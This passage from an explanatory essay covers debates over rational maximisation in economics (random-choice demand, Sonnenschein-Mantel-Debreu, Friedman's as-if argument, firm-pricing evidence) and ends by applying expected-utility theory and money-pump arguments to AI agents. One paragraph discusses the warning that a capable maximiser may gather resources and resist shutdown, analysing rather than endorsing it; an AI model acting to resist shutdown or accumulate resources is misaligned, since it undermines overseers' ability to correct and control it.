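A model of random trading can even account for some differences between shares on a real exchange. *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets* (Farmer, Patelli and Zovko, 2005) modelled traders on the London Stock Exchange as placing orders at random, and compared the model with data for 11 shares. The model explained 96% of the variation among the shares in the gap between the best buying and selling prices. However, it uses order rates measured from the data, so it does not explain why people trade one share more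 than another or predict whether a price will rise.

### An orderly market can still waste gains

Becker's random shoppers do not follow even Gode and Sunder's version of the budget rule, because they never compare a good's price with what it is worth to them. Suppose that, at the original prices, one shopper picks 9 apples and 3 nuts and another picks 3 apples and 9 nuts. Together they buy 12 of each, as two maximisers of a × n would. But if both value their baskets by a × n, each has a utility of 27 instead of the 36 a maximiser would get. Both would reach 36 if the first traded 3 apples for 3 of the second's nuts.

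The totals are right but the outcome is inefficient, so Becker's result does not extend to the first welfare theorem. Sundstrom draws this conclusion, as do Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer apply Friedman's test, which judges a theory by how well it predicts. If random and rational shoppers yield the same prediction, the test gives no reason to prefer the assumption that shoppers are rational, and the claim that markets are efficient loses its support.

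*Irrationality proofness* (2013) proves that competition can keep production efficient when some firms are irrational, provided that the rational firms can make everything the irrational ones can and that the rational firms' costs do not rise too much as they expand. A firm that wastes materials, for example, may lose its customers to a rival. Competition does not correct consumers' mistakes in this way, because no rival takes over a household that buys the wrong food.

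### Maximisers in an unstable market

In a variation on the earlier example, Ann starts with 12 apples, Ben starts with 12 nuts, and both have new tastes. Ann eats two apples with every nut, Ben eats two nuts with every apple, and neither has any use for more of one good without the other. Both rank all baskets consistently and always choose the best one they can afford.

At a price of 1 apple per nut, Ann keeps 8 apples and buys 4 nuts, while Ben keeps 8 nuts and buys 4 apples, so supply equals demand. If the price of a nut rises to 2 apples, Ann buys only 3 nuts. But Ben's 12 nuts are now worth 24 apples instead of 12, and because he is richer, he keeps 9.6 nuts to eat instead of 8. Together they want 12.6 nuts, up from 12 at the lower price and more than the 12 that exist.

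If shortages push prices up, the price of a nut will keep rising until apples are worthless and Ben has all the nuts. If the price starts a little below 1, it will keep falling until nuts are worthless. After the slightest disturbance, the market moves away from the only equilibrium in which both of them eat.

The income effect is the change in someone's purchases that comes from being richer or poorer. A higher price for nuts moves wealth from Ann to Ben, who spends a larger share of his wealth on nuts than Ann does. If both spent an extra apple's worth of income in the same way, moving wealth between them would not change total demand, and the market would be stable.

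Shoppers who choose at random, as Becker's do, would do better here. Suppose a crowd of them with 12 apples each replaces Ann, and an equally large crowd with 12 nuts each replaces Ben. At a price of 1 apple per nut, people in each crowd want 6 nuts on average, so the market balances. At 2 apples per nut, the apple owners want 3 nuts on average and the nut owners still want 6. Together they want 9 nuts for every 12 that exist, so the price falls back.

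Between 1972 and 1974, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that such trouble is possible in almost any form. Their theorem concerns excess demand, the quantity of each good that people want minus the quantity that exists. Write p for the list of prices and Z(p) for the excess demands of the whole economy. When everybody maximises under the usual assumptions, Z has three properties:

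- it is continuous, so a tiny change in prices never makes demand jump;
- p · Z(p) = 0, so the total value of all shortages equals the total value of all surpluses (Walras's law);
- Z(λp) = Z(p) for any positive λ, so only relative prices matter.

Ann and Ben's market satisfies all three. At a price of 2 apples per nut, for instance, it has a shortage of 0.6 nuts, which is worth the same as its surplus of 1.2 apples.

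According to the Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem, maximisation guarantees nothing else about Z. *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (Kirman 1992) gives Debreu's version. For any function with the three properties and any minimum price ε above zero, however small, there is a finite group of consumers whose total excess demand equals that function at all prices above ε. These are textbook consumers, who start with some of every good, always prefer more to less, and prefer a mixture of two equally good baskets to either basket alone.

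One can therefore draw an excess demand curve that crosses zero five times, and some economy of maximisers will have those five equilibria. An economist predicting the effect of a tax in that economy has to know which equilibrium it will move to, and the theory does not determine which. It also does not guarantee that prices will return to an equilibrium after a disturbance. The proofs that an equilibrium exists and is efficient still hold, because neither requires it to be unique or stable, but people benefit little from an efficient equilibrium if the market moves away from it.

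The theorem shows only what could happen, and Debreu's proof uses unusual consumers, each of whom always wants more of one particular good than he owns, whatever the prices. But Alan Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showed in 1986 that the result holds even if everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income. Yves Balasko objected the same year that the theorem does not cover prices close to zero, where economists do know something about how demand behaves. Kirman thought this made no real difference to his argument.

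### One consumer for a whole economy

Many macroeconomists avoided these problems by treating all the consumers in an economy as one utility maximiser, the representative agent. A model with a single textbook consumer has a unique and stable equilibrium, so it gives definite answers. Kirman argued in a 1992 article that economists had no justification for treating consumers this way. Even if every consumer maximises utility, their combined purchases can violate the axiom of revealed preference.

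Even if total purchases match those of a single maximiser, a change in policy may break the match. Kirman cites a study by Paul Kupiec and Steven Sharpe of margin requirements, which make investors put up more of their own money when they buy shares on credit. The requirements affect only some investors, so a representative investor who matched the market before the change no longer matches it afterwards.

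Even if a representative agent's purchases match the group's total purchases, its preferences can be a bad guide to the group's welfare. In an example that Michael Jerison devised in 1984, two people always receive fixed shares of total income, and together they buy exactly what one maximiser would buy. Jerison compares two combinations of prices and total income. The representative agent prefers the basket it buys in the first situation, but both people prefer what they get in the second, so a government that followed the agent's ranking would choose the situation they both like less. This can happen because the agent's preferences are constructed to reproduce total purchases, which do not show who consumes what.

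Kirman also thought that the representative agent had created new puzzles. In the United States, total consumption changes more smoothly than a single far-sighted consumer's would if his labour income changed as the country's does. Economists explained this by assuming that this consumer had increasingly complicated beliefs about his future income. Richard Clarida found a simpler explanation in 1991. In his model, people of different ages each save for retirement, and their total consumption is smooth although none of them is unusual.

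Later work supports Kirman's suspicion. In *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, An, Chang and Kim (2008) built a model in which workers differ, cannot insure themselves fully, and can choose whether to work but not how many hours. A single household would have produced the same total employment, consumption and wages only if its preferences shifted over time or violated the usual assumptions. Economists often find the same odd preferences when they fit a single household to American data. An economist who did not know how the model worked might have concluded that the workers were irrational.

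### What can restore order

Defenders of the standard theory reply that real people differ in fairly regular ways, and that these differences can make total demand better behaved than anybody's own. In 1983 Werner Hildenbrand proved a result of this kind about incomes. Suppose that everyone with income m buys the same amount x(m) of a good, and that a proportion ρ(m) of people have that income. When the price rises slightly, people become poorer in proportion to how much of the good they buy, so the income effect cuts each person's purchases by x(m)x′(m) per unit of price rise. On average the cut is

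∫ x(m)x′(m)ρ(m) dm = −½ ∫ x(m)²ρ′(m) dm,

provided that people with no income buy nothing and that ρ falls to zero at the highest incomes. If each income class is smaller than the one below it, ρ′ is negative and the average cut is positive. The income effect then strengthens the law of demand for the group, even if the good is one that some people buy less of as they get richer.

Real income distributions do not have that shape, because few people have the lowest incomes and the number of people rises with income before it falls. Hildenbrand also took incomes as given, whereas Ben's income rose with the price of nuts. Hildenbrand later offered an argument that does not need that distribution, and Jean-Michel Grandmont obtained similar results from differences in taste. In Grandmont's 1991 example, tastes are so spread out that a higher price for one good always raises total demand for the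 others, which makes the equilibrium unique and stable.

These replies support the use of supply and demand, but they do little to support the rational maximiser. Grandmont requires individuals only to stay within their budgets. As their tastes become more spread out, total demand approaches that of a single consumer who spends a fixed share of income on each good, which is also what Becker got from random choice. Kirman called the result "highly destructive" for economists who wanted to derive well-behaved demand from individual maximisation.

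### How far Coase was right

Coase claimed that price theory needs only the law of demand, which he thought held for groups "in almost all circumstances". For purchases made with money, these results support him better than his own arguments do. Random choice is enough to produce the law, and maximisation doesn't guarantee it, so the law is a generalisation about how groups behave, as Coase presented it, rather than a consequence of rationality. His "almost all" also looks about right. Ann and Ben break the law because one of them owns all the nuts and both spend a large part of their wealth on them, whereas someone who owns no orchard and spends 1% of her income on nuts is hardly any poorer when the price doubles.

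But Coase applied the law of demand to danger as well as money, and Becker's argument does not cover danger because it depends on people having a limited income. Pedestrians have no similar limit on the danger they can accept, so if they decided at random whether to cross a road, they would cross just as often when it became more dangerous. To predict that fewer will cross, Coase has to assume that people notice the danger, dislike it and act accordingly. This assumes far less than utility maximisation, since one of Simon's satisficers would do the same, but it is still an assumption about how individuals choose.

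Random choice also fails to predict behaviour when people respond to something other than their present budget. If a government announces that petrol will cost more from tomorrow, drivers queue for it today, although today's prices and incomes have not changed. Random shoppers would buy the same amount as yesterday. They would also ignore a report that a food is poisonous and bid the same in an auction whatever they learned about their rivals. *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior* contains other predictions that depend on people choosing purposefully, including that they collect more information before buying a house than before buying a sofa.

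A defender of maximisation can fairly cite such cases as evidence that people do not choose at random. They are weaker evidence that people maximise, because a driver only has to prefer the lower price to fill his tank today, and can do so without working out the best amount to buy.

Another reason Coase needs purposeful consumers is that he judged policies by the market value of production, which reflects what people want only if they pay more for what they want more. Becker's random shoppers would spend half their income on nuts, on average, whether nuts nourished them or made them ill. Their demand curves would slope downwards, as Coase's price theory requires, but by his test a larger crop of harmful nuts would count as an improvement.

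## Whether firms maximise profit, or competition makes it seem so

Coase gave up the utility-maximising consumer but kept the profit-seeking producer. But a firm can seek profit and still earn less than it could. Since the 1930s, economists have argued about whether firms earn as much profit as they can, and whether competition would lead to much the same prices even if they didn't.

### What businessmen told economists

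In the standard theory of the firm, a firm maximises profit by expanding output until marginal cost equals marginal revenue. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. Marginal revenue is what selling that unit adds to the firm's receipts, after allowing for any price cut needed to sell it.

In 1939 Robert Hall and Charles Hitch reported on interviews that a group of Oxford economists had held with 38 British businessmen. Most of the businessmen did not think in terms of maximising profit. They worked out the average cost of a unit, including a share of overheads such as rent, and added something for profit. Hall and Hitch called this rule of thumb "full cost". Heflebower (1955), in *Full Costs, Cost Changes, and Prices*, explains that it looked like heresy because the rule leaves demand out of the price, and so would maximise profit only by accident.

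Suppose a factory spends $10 on wages and materials for each chair and $30,000 a year on overheads. In a normal year it sells 10,000 chairs, so overheads come to $3 a chair. The owner adds $2 for profit and charges $15.

Suppose also that a 1% rise in price always loses the factory about 3% of its sales. If it charges p, it sells k/p³ chairs, where k measures the strength of demand, and its profit before overheads is (p − 10)k/p³. A small increase in price raises the margin by a fraction 1/(p − 10) for each dollar and cuts sales by a fraction 3/p. The two effects balance when

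p = 3(p − 10), which gives p = 15.

The owner has found the best price without looking for it. That price does not depend on k, so $15 is still best in a slump that halves sales at every price. A maximiser would also leave the price alone, so a firm that ignores a fall in demand may still be maximising profit.

The two methods give different prices when the rent rises by $10,000. The full-cost formula now gives $16, but a maximiser stays at $15 because the rent does not affect the cost of making another chair. At $16 the factory sells about 8,240 chairs and makes about $560 a year less than the $10,000 profit it would have made at $15. An interviewer who asks the owner how he sets his prices will not learn whether he makes this mistake.

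The businessmen also allowed for exceptions to the full-cost rule. Hall and Hitch found a few who might charge more than full cost when demand was exceptionally high, and a larger number who might charge less when it was exceptionally low. Heflebower adds that General Motors had an elaborate formula for its standard price but generally charged less. In many firms, managers seem to have started with the formula's price, but competition either changed that price afterwards or had already determined the size of the margin.

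Lester (1946), in *Shortcomings of Marginal Analysis for Wage-Employment Problems*, applied the argument to the labour market. The theory predicts that a firm will employ fewer people if wages rise and nothing else changes. Lester surveyed manufacturers in the American South, and most told him that employment depended on how much they could sell. When asked how they would respond to higher wages, they talked about improving management, installing new machinery and trying harder to sell, and seldom about cutting output.

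Fritz Machlup replied in the same year that Lester had misunderstood the theory. A driver deciding whether to overtake a lorry does not calculate speeds and distances, but an observer who did would predict his decision fairly well. Machlup argued that businessmen judge marginal cost and revenue in the same rough way, and may describe their prices as "cost plus a fair profit" because it sounds reasonable to customers and officials. He also held that the relevant costs and revenues are the ones the businessman believes he faces. This protects the theory from the questionnaires, but if only the businessman's own guesses count, almost any decision can pass as maximising. Milton Friedman, who was on Machlup's side, thought Machlup came "perilously close" to a tautology.

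Lester had also offered evidence about what firms did, citing employment in Germany under a hiring scheme of 1932 and in the United States after changes in the minimum wage. He claimed that neither fitted the theory. According to Friedman, only Stigler's short comment discussed this evidence. Much later, in 1994, David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had just raised its minimum wage, with others in neighbouring Pennsylvania, and found no loss of jobs in New Jersey. Critics disputed the data. Lester's evidence was of the right kind, but it tested profit maximisation together with particular assumptions about the labour market. Even if Card and Krueger's finding is right, it does not refute profit maximisation, because an employer who has to raise everybody's pay to attract one more worker may find it profitable to hire more people once the law sets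 the wage.

### Survival without calculation

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, tried to do without the assumption that businessmen maximise profit. He began with the economist Gerhard Tintner's argument that when the future is uncertain, each action a firm might take has a range of possible results. If one action has a higher average profit and a wider spread than another, it makes no sense to ask which "maximises profit". A manager may prefer one range of results to the other, but that preference depends on more than a wish for profit.

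Alchian then turned to what happens after firms make their decisions. Firms that lose money disappear and profitable firms continue, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the travellers will be later, although none of them chose it for the petrol. If the petrol stations move to another road, the pattern of traffic will change even though no traveller changes course.

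The argument bears directly on Lester's survey. Take two ways of running a workshop, and let each machine cost 100:

| | Workers | Machines | Cost when the wage is 30 | Cost when the wage is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop A | 10 | 1 | 400 | 600 |
| Workshop B | 5 | 3 | 450 | 550 |

Suppose workshop A employs more workers per machine than workshop B, and both produce the same amount. A is cheaper to run at the lower wage and B at the higher one. If the wage rises and no owner changes his mix of workers and machines, workshops like A will lose money and close, and those like B will take their customers. The industry will end up with fewer workers per machine, as the theory of the maximising firm predicts, even though every owner could truthfully tell an interviewer that he had not reduced his workforce because of the wage.

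Alchian thought that businessmen copy successful firms rather than act at random. In his fuller account, they adopt whatever these firms seem to have in common, including conventional mark-ups. Some copy badly and discover something new by mistake. Businessmen also learn by trial and error, but he doubted that this would lead them to the best policy. He compared the learner to a short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but might have to go down again to reach the top of the mound. If conditions keep changing, the firm can't even tell whether its last move was an improvement.

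Alchian was careful not to overstate what selection could achieve. A firm can survive without maximising profit, as long as it makes some profit and does better than its actual rivals. Similarly, someone wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". Long survival does not prove skill either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins all day, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss has lost his lead. After ten years, a hundred or so pairs would still be playing.

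Later writers have often made Alchian's conclusion stronger. According to his biography on the economics website Econlib, the firms that survive are those whose managers "came close to maximizing profits", by luck or by design. Alchian warned that economists might be going too far in arguing for anything like that. *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of the article, finds that evolutionary economists admire it for reviving their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of maximisation. The article supports the evolutionary economists' reading better, because it gives a reason to expect firms to change in the direction standard theory predicts, but no reason to think they will reach the best point.

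### Friedman's as-if argument

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, used selection for a different purpose. He held that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts what it is meant to explain, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. For example, someone could predict where a tree's leaves will be thickest by supposing that each leaf deliberately seeks as much sunlight as it can get. Leaves do not seek anything, but the prediction is right because they grow better in the sun. Similarly, an expert billiard player makes his shots as if he knew the mathematics, and he would not be an expert if he could not get the same results some other way.

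According to the as-if argument, firms behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products and set marginal cost equal to marginal revenue, and the manager's actual reasoning is irrelevant. Friedman compared asking businessmen about their decisions with asking octogenarians how they account for their long lives. He accepted that businessmen's answers might suggest new hypotheses, but considered them almost useless for testing one.

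Friedman was confident in the hypothesis that firms maximise profit partly because of "natural selection": firms that happen to act like maximisers prosper and expand, while the rest lose resources. He thought it more important that economists had applied the hypothesis countless times without its implications being contradicted, though he admitted that this evidence was scattered through the literature and extremely hard to document. He also counted economists' continued use of the hypothesis in its favour, but this is weak evidence if, as Lazear reported, they almost never abandon it.

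Friedman's rule seems right about some criticisms. Every theory leaves things out, and an economist studying wheat prices does not need to know the colour of the traders' eyes. The rule works less well when circumstances change. Friedman pointed out that the formula for a body falling in a vacuum is accurate for a heavy ball dropped from a roof but useless for a feather. A physicist who knows that the formula ignores air can guess that it will fail for the feather before dropping it. Picchio's *When the "Realism of Assumptions" Mattered* recounts a similar objection by Hausman. A used-car buyer wants a car that drives well, but a test drive is not the only useful evidence, because looking under the bonnet may reveal a fault that the drive did not.

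Picchio's main point is that Friedman himself examined a theory's assumptions. In 1968 he criticised the Phillips curve, a statistical relationship on which governments relied when they accepted some inflation in return for lower unemployment. The curve still seemed to predict well, so by his 1953 rule Friedman should have waited for its predictions to fail. Instead he objected that it took no proper account of workers' expectations about prices, and that once workers had come to expect inflation, accepting it would no longer lower unemployment. The events of the 1970s proved him largely right.

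### Coase's reply

Coase answered Friedman in a lecture of November 1981, published in 1982 and reprinted in a later collection as *How Should Economists Choose* (Coase 1988). He treated the question as one about economists' behaviour, and looked at how they had taken up three theories in the 1930s: Friedrich Hayek's account of slumps, Keynes's *General Theory*, and the theory of imperfect competition. He argued that economists had adopted each theory quickly, without waiting for anyone to test its predictions. He did not think they could have done otherwise, because testing is hard work and people seldom undertake it for a theory that nobody yet believes.

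Coase also distrusted the tests that economists do carry out. In a passage that Antidismal (2017) reprints, he said that they tend to get the result their theory leads them to expect, and recalled telling an audience in the 1960s that "if you torture the data enough, nature will always confess".

Coase also argued that a theory, unlike a bus timetable, helps people to organise their thoughts, in a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2012). If he had to choose, he would prefer a theory that gives insight into how the system works but predicts badly to one that predicts well but gives little insight. He suggested that one could have predicted American policy on oil and gas in the 1970s by assuming that the government wanted to enrich the OPEC countries and impoverish Americans, though nobody would accept that as an explanation.

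A reader commenting on the example at Econlib (2013) objected that Friedman wanted theories that predict well over a wide range of cases, and that a theory of a government working for OPEC would fail as soon as anyone applied it to another subject. This is a fair answer to the example, but it doesn't refute Coase's preference for theories that explain. Explanation matters most when somebody wants to change the system. A regulator who knows only that firms have behaved like maximisers so far can't say whether they will do so under new rules. If she knows that competition has been removing the firms that didn't, she can expect firms to behave less like maximisers once the rules protect them from failure.

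Coase's history also has a gap, because how economists choose theories does not settle how they should choose them. In *Ronald Coase and the Methodology of Economics*, Peltzman accepts Coase's claim that much empirical work tests no theory. He adds that rigour limits economists to a narrow range of questions, but that they hold back progress when they too readily accept unscientific ways of comparing theories.

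Bertrand (2016), in *Coase's choice of methodology*, reads the lecture as an example of Coase's own economics. Coase treats theories as competing in a market for ideas, which, like any market, has rules, in this case set by the profession. Bertrand asks how he avoids relativism, since the theory that wins over economists need not be true. She answers that Coase thought economists choose theories partly for institutional reasons and partly because they want to understand the world. This leaves him relying on the profession's rules to reward understanding. When economists praised ideal governments, Coase asked what real ones do, and one could similarly ask whether real journals reward understanding.

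### What selection needs

The as-if argument depends heavily on natural selection, and in 1964 Sidney Winter examined whether selection could do what Friedman required. His first objection concerned persistence. Friedman had written that a firm's behaviour might come from "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot". But if a firm hits on the right price by chance and prospers, and then chooses at random again the following year, competition has only produced a larger firm that chooses at random. Selection can favour a good way of behaving only if firms stick to it. (Alchian's travellers pass this test, because each stays on his road.)

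For competition to make firms look like profit maximisers, profitable firms must also grow. If the owner of the best workshop is content with one workshop, its competitors keep their customers. Some firm must already be using the best method, since competition cannot select a method nobody has tried. That method must also remain the best for long enough to spread.

Selection may take a very long time. Suppose that well-run firms earn 10% a year on their capital, badly run ones earn 6%, and all of them reinvest everything. If the well-run firms begin with 1% of the industry's capital, they will have about 2% after twenty years and will need about 124 years to reach half. If technology or tastes change every twenty years, so that a different method becomes the best, the best method will always change again before the firms using it dominate the industry. Selection works faster against firms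 that lose money than against those that merely earn less, and it would hardly affect the chair factory that gives up $560 a year.

Richard Nelson and Winter built a theory from these conditions in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Their firms follow routines, settled ways of producing, pricing and investing, which play the part of genes. A firm keeps its routines while its profits are satisfactory. Otherwise it looks for something better among methods close to its own, or copies a rival. Nelson and Winter simulated an economy of such firms and compared it with American figures for 1909–49 that economists had explained by assuming that firms maximise. The simulation produced broadly similar movements in output, wages and capital per worker. Like Becker's random shoppers, it shows that a good fit with total figures is poor evidence that anyone maximised. The simulation was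 a demonstration more than a test, because Nelson and Winter could choose its settings.

Selection can work against firms that maximise profit. Mark Schaffer pointed out in 1989 that when only a few firms share a market, one can gain on its rivals by accepting a lower profit. Suppose two firms produce the same good at a cost of 2 a unit, and the price is 14 minus their total output. If each chooses the most profitable output given the other's, both produce 4, the price is 6, and each earns a profit of 16. If one then raises its output to 6, the price falls to 4 and its profit falls to 12, but the other firm's profit falls to 8. If investors put their money into whichever firm earns more, the firm that stopped maximising will grow. Once both produce 6, the price is 2 and neither earns a profit. Selection has then removed the firms that maximised profit and produced the price that economists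 expect from perfect competition.

In 1999 Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner published a model in which, after a long enough time, practically all the surviving firms are ones that did not maximise their value to their owners, even if new maximisers keep entering. Each firm has uncertain earnings and a reserve of cash, and it fails when the cash runs out. Owners who want the most valuable stream of dividends limit the reserve because they prefer to have the money sooner. Their firm is then certain to fail eventually, when a long enough run of losses uses up the reserve. A firm that keeps more of its earnings than its owners' interests justify may never fail.

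Neither model describes a typical industry, and "eventually" may mean a long time, but they show that selection need not favour maximisers. Data from real industries suggest that competition removes weak firms, but slowly. Less productive plants close more often than others, yet Chad Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the productivity range makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom.

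### Profit that firms leave behind

If firms maximise profit, an outsider should not be able to raise a firm's profit by giving it advice. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested this in an experiment, published in 2013, on 17 firms near Mumbai that wove cotton cloth and typically employed a few hundred people. A consulting company spent a month examining plants at all of the firms. At 11 of them, chosen at random, it stayed for another four months to help introduce practices that were standard elsewhere, such as recording defects, maintaining the looms regularly and tracking yarn stocks.

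Productivity in the plants that got this help rose by 17% in the first year compared with the others. Bloom and colleagues estimated that the help raised each plant's profit by about $300,000 a year, more than it would have cost at commercial rates. Within three years the firms that received the help had also opened more plants.

Many owners had not adopted some of the practices because they had never heard of them, and others did not believe the practices would be profitable. Some thought their quality was good because it matched that of other local firms, which is the standard Alchian said competition would enforce. Competition also put little pressure on badly managed firms. Tariffs kept out foreign cloth, and owners were reluctant to let anyone outside the family run a plant, so the number of sons and brothers available limited how fast a well-managed firm could expand.

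A defender of maximisation can reply, as Becker did about missed opportunities in general, that taking the profit would have had some hidden cost. Coase's account of opportunity cost makes this reply easy. The Cato Institute article quotes his remark that covering costs and maximising profits are "essentially two ways of expressing the same phenomenon". If cost also includes the owner's worry, his dislike of strangers and the effort of learning, no firm can fail to maximise. But what it maximises no longer appears in its accounts, so profit loses its advantage over utility.

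Researchers can avoid this by looking for the cost. David Atkin and colleagues did so in Sialkot, a city in Pakistan that makes footballs. They invented a cutting tool that wasted less material and gave it to randomly chosen producers. Fifteen months later few were using it, although nearly all would have gained. The researchers suspected that the cutters were resisting it. Firms paid them by the piece, so they got nothing for saving material, and the tool slowed them down at first. Some had told their employers that it did not work. In a second experiment, the researchers offered one cutter and one printer in each firm about a month's earnings for showing the owner that they could use it. More firms then adopted it.

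So there was a cost inside the firm. This only partly supports the assumption that firms maximise profit, because the payment was small compared with what the firm stood to gain, and an owner who understood the problem could have offered it himself. The owner lacked information that his employees had a reason to keep from him.

Sometimes no such cost turns up. Rema Hanna, Sendhil Mullainathan and Joshua Schwartzstein studied seaweed farmers in Indonesia, who grow new plants from cuttings tied to lines. The size of the cutting affects the harvest, but most farmers did not know what size they used. Taking part in a trial on their own plots did not change their methods, even though they could see the results. They changed their methods after the researchers gave them a summary that pointed out the connection between size and harvest. Changing the size involves no obvious sacrifice, so the most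 likely explanation is that the farmers had never thought to look at it.

Even large companies with plenty of data can fail to set the most profitable prices. Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow (2019) examined prices at 73 American chains of supermarkets, drugstores and general stores. Most charged nearly the same price for a product in all their branches, in rich districts and poor ones, although customers in some places were much more sensitive to price than others. They estimated that the median chain gave up about $16 million a year by not varying its prices. Price differences between chains were closer to what profit maximisation would imply, so the theory describes a chain's general price level better than its prices in particular branches.

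People in the industry offered two explanations, inertia among managers and a fear that customers would resent paying more than people in the next town. That resentment would be an unmeasured cost, and if it came to more than $16 million, uniform prices would be the right policy. Andrew Butters, Daniel Sacks and Boyoung Seo (2022) found that when a local tax raised the cost of a product, chains raised its price in the affected branches. Chains can therefore set different prices in different places. They respond to local costs but largely ignore local demand, much as Hall and Hitch's businessmen said they did. This doesn't rule out resentment, because customers may accept a higher price that passes on a tax but resent one based on what local people are willing to pay.

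The pricing of Lyft, the American taxi-hailing company, is harder to reconcile with profit maximisation. John List and colleagues (2023) found that it had not been using prices that end in 99 cents, an old retail practice. In an experiment with 21 million passengers, demand jumped when a fare fell just below a whole dollar, for example from $14.00 to $13.99, and these drops accounted for about half of the total response to price. If passengers had kept behaving this way, Lyft could have earned roughly $160 million more a year by setting fares just below the dollar. The company set its prices by computer and could run experiments on millions of people, so the costs of changing prices and of learning how passengers would respond both seem too small to explain why it did not. It might have worried about looking cheap, but that worry would have had to be strong enough to outweigh the extra earnings.

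In each of these cases the researchers compared a firm's choices with those of a single decision-maker pursuing profit. Ali Hortaçsu and colleagues (2024) had access to a large American airline's internal data and pricing models, and found that no single profit-maximiser could have chosen its fares. One department decided which fares to offer, another forecast demand, and a formula combined their work without taking full account of how passengers switch between flights. The researchers could explain the prices once they included the departments in their model. They also calculated that the airline's passengers and shareholders, taken together, would be worse off if it priced like a single rational maximiser. Coase had complained in 1988 that economists were left with firms that had no organisation, and leaving out this airline's organisation was enough to get its prices wrong.

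## What the debates imply for formal models of goal-directed agents

Economists could explain the airline's fares only by modelling its departments separately. Theorists face a similar choice with anything that seems to pursue goals, such as a committee, an animal or a computer program. They can treat it as a single rational maximiser, or describe the parts and procedures that produce its behaviour. The best-known argument for treating it as a maximiser starts from a theorem about gambles.

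### Four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns preferences among lotteries, each of which gives certain outcomes with known probabilities. The usual modern version has four axioms. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, which any utility function requires of a ranking, here applied to lotteries. The other two hold for any lotteries L, M and N:

- Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, then it prefers some gamble between L and N to M, and prefers M to some other gamble between L and N.
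- Independence: if it prefers L to M, it also prefers a chance p of L, and otherwise N, to the same chance of M, and otherwise N.

An agent satisfies all four exactly when some utility function u describes its choices, so that it always prefers the lottery with the higher value of

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The Allais choices violate the independence axiom. Researchers still use the axioms as a standard of rationality, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) applies them to language models.

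A small example shows why utilities are multiplied by probabilities. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday to a dinner and a dinner to nothing, and that the holiday has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0. By continuity, some chance of the holiday is as good to the agent as the dinner. If that chance is 0.6, the dinner has a utility of 0.6. Suppose the agent is then offered an even chance of the dinner or nothing. By independence, replacing the dinner with a 0.6 chance of the holiday makes no difference to the agent, and this gives a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 chance of the holiday. The agent should therefore prefer the gamble to a 0.25 chance of the holiday, but not to a 0.35 chance.

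The theorem describes an agent's choices without specifying the mechanism that produces them, so the agent need not do the multiplication that the theorist did. A machine that looked up its answers in a long table would satisfy the theorem if the answers were consistent, even though it would calculate nothing and its table would contain no goal.

### Why any behaviour maximises something

The axioms also don't specify what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is the whole history of what a system does and what happens to it, then every system maximises some utility function, even a broken toy car that drives in circles. One such function assigns 1 to every history in which the system acts as it actually would and 0 to every other history.

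Bales (2023), in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, gives the example of an agent that swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. An observer can describe these seemingly circular preferences as consistent by saying that the agent prefers a banana at the first moment to an apple at the first moment, a carrot at the second to a banana at the second, and so on. Hodgson complained about the same kind of redescription. Bales concludes that if the utility function can take any form, we learn nothing about what an agent will do from being told that it maximises expected utility.

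The claim that an agent maximises a utility function rules out some behaviour once the theorist restricts the function. If utility depends only on what the agent holds at the end and rises with money, no function fits the fruit trader, because it could have kept its apple and its three pennies. Both restrictions are necessary, because an agent that enjoyed losing money could make the same trades without being inconsistent.

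Economists usually assume that people care about goods and money, but there is no obvious equivalent for a machine. Bales suggests studying what current training methods produce, or assuming that successful agents have fairly simple utility functions. Either way, the theorist has to add an assumption about the machine.

That assumption matters for AI safety researchers' common warning that a capable maximiser will gather resources and resist shutdown. A system whose utility depends on the state of the world in fifty years may well have reason to do both, but one whose utility depends only on giving each question the answer it would give anyway has no reason to do either.

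### The money pump

The usual reason for expecting capable agents to satisfy the axioms is that violating them will make an agent lose things it values. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* opens by asking why an artificial intelligence would care that expected utility is popular with academics. The possibility of such losses gives it a better reason to care about expected utility than academic popularity does.

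Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 to swap any of these for the one it prefers. It starts with A.

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | 1 |
| 2 | C | B | 2 |
| 3 | B | A | 3 |

It ends with what it had at the start and is 3 poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump.

An agent that looks ahead can escape this money pump. If it knows that all three offers are coming, it can see that accepting B will lead it back to A, which it likes less than C. So it stops after the first trade, having paid 1 for something it wanted. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) sets a harder test, in which the agent must end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face.

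The same agent fails this test if it has no money at stake except in the first of these choices:

1. Pay 1 for A and stop, or go on.
2. Take B and stop, or go on.
3. Take A for nothing, or take C for nothing.

The agent would take C at the third choice, because it prefers C to A. It would therefore take B at the second choice, to avoid ending with C. So at the first choice it expects to get B if it goes on, and it pays 1 for A instead. It could have had A for free by going on twice, but it did not because it foresaw its own later choices.

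### Gaps in a ranking

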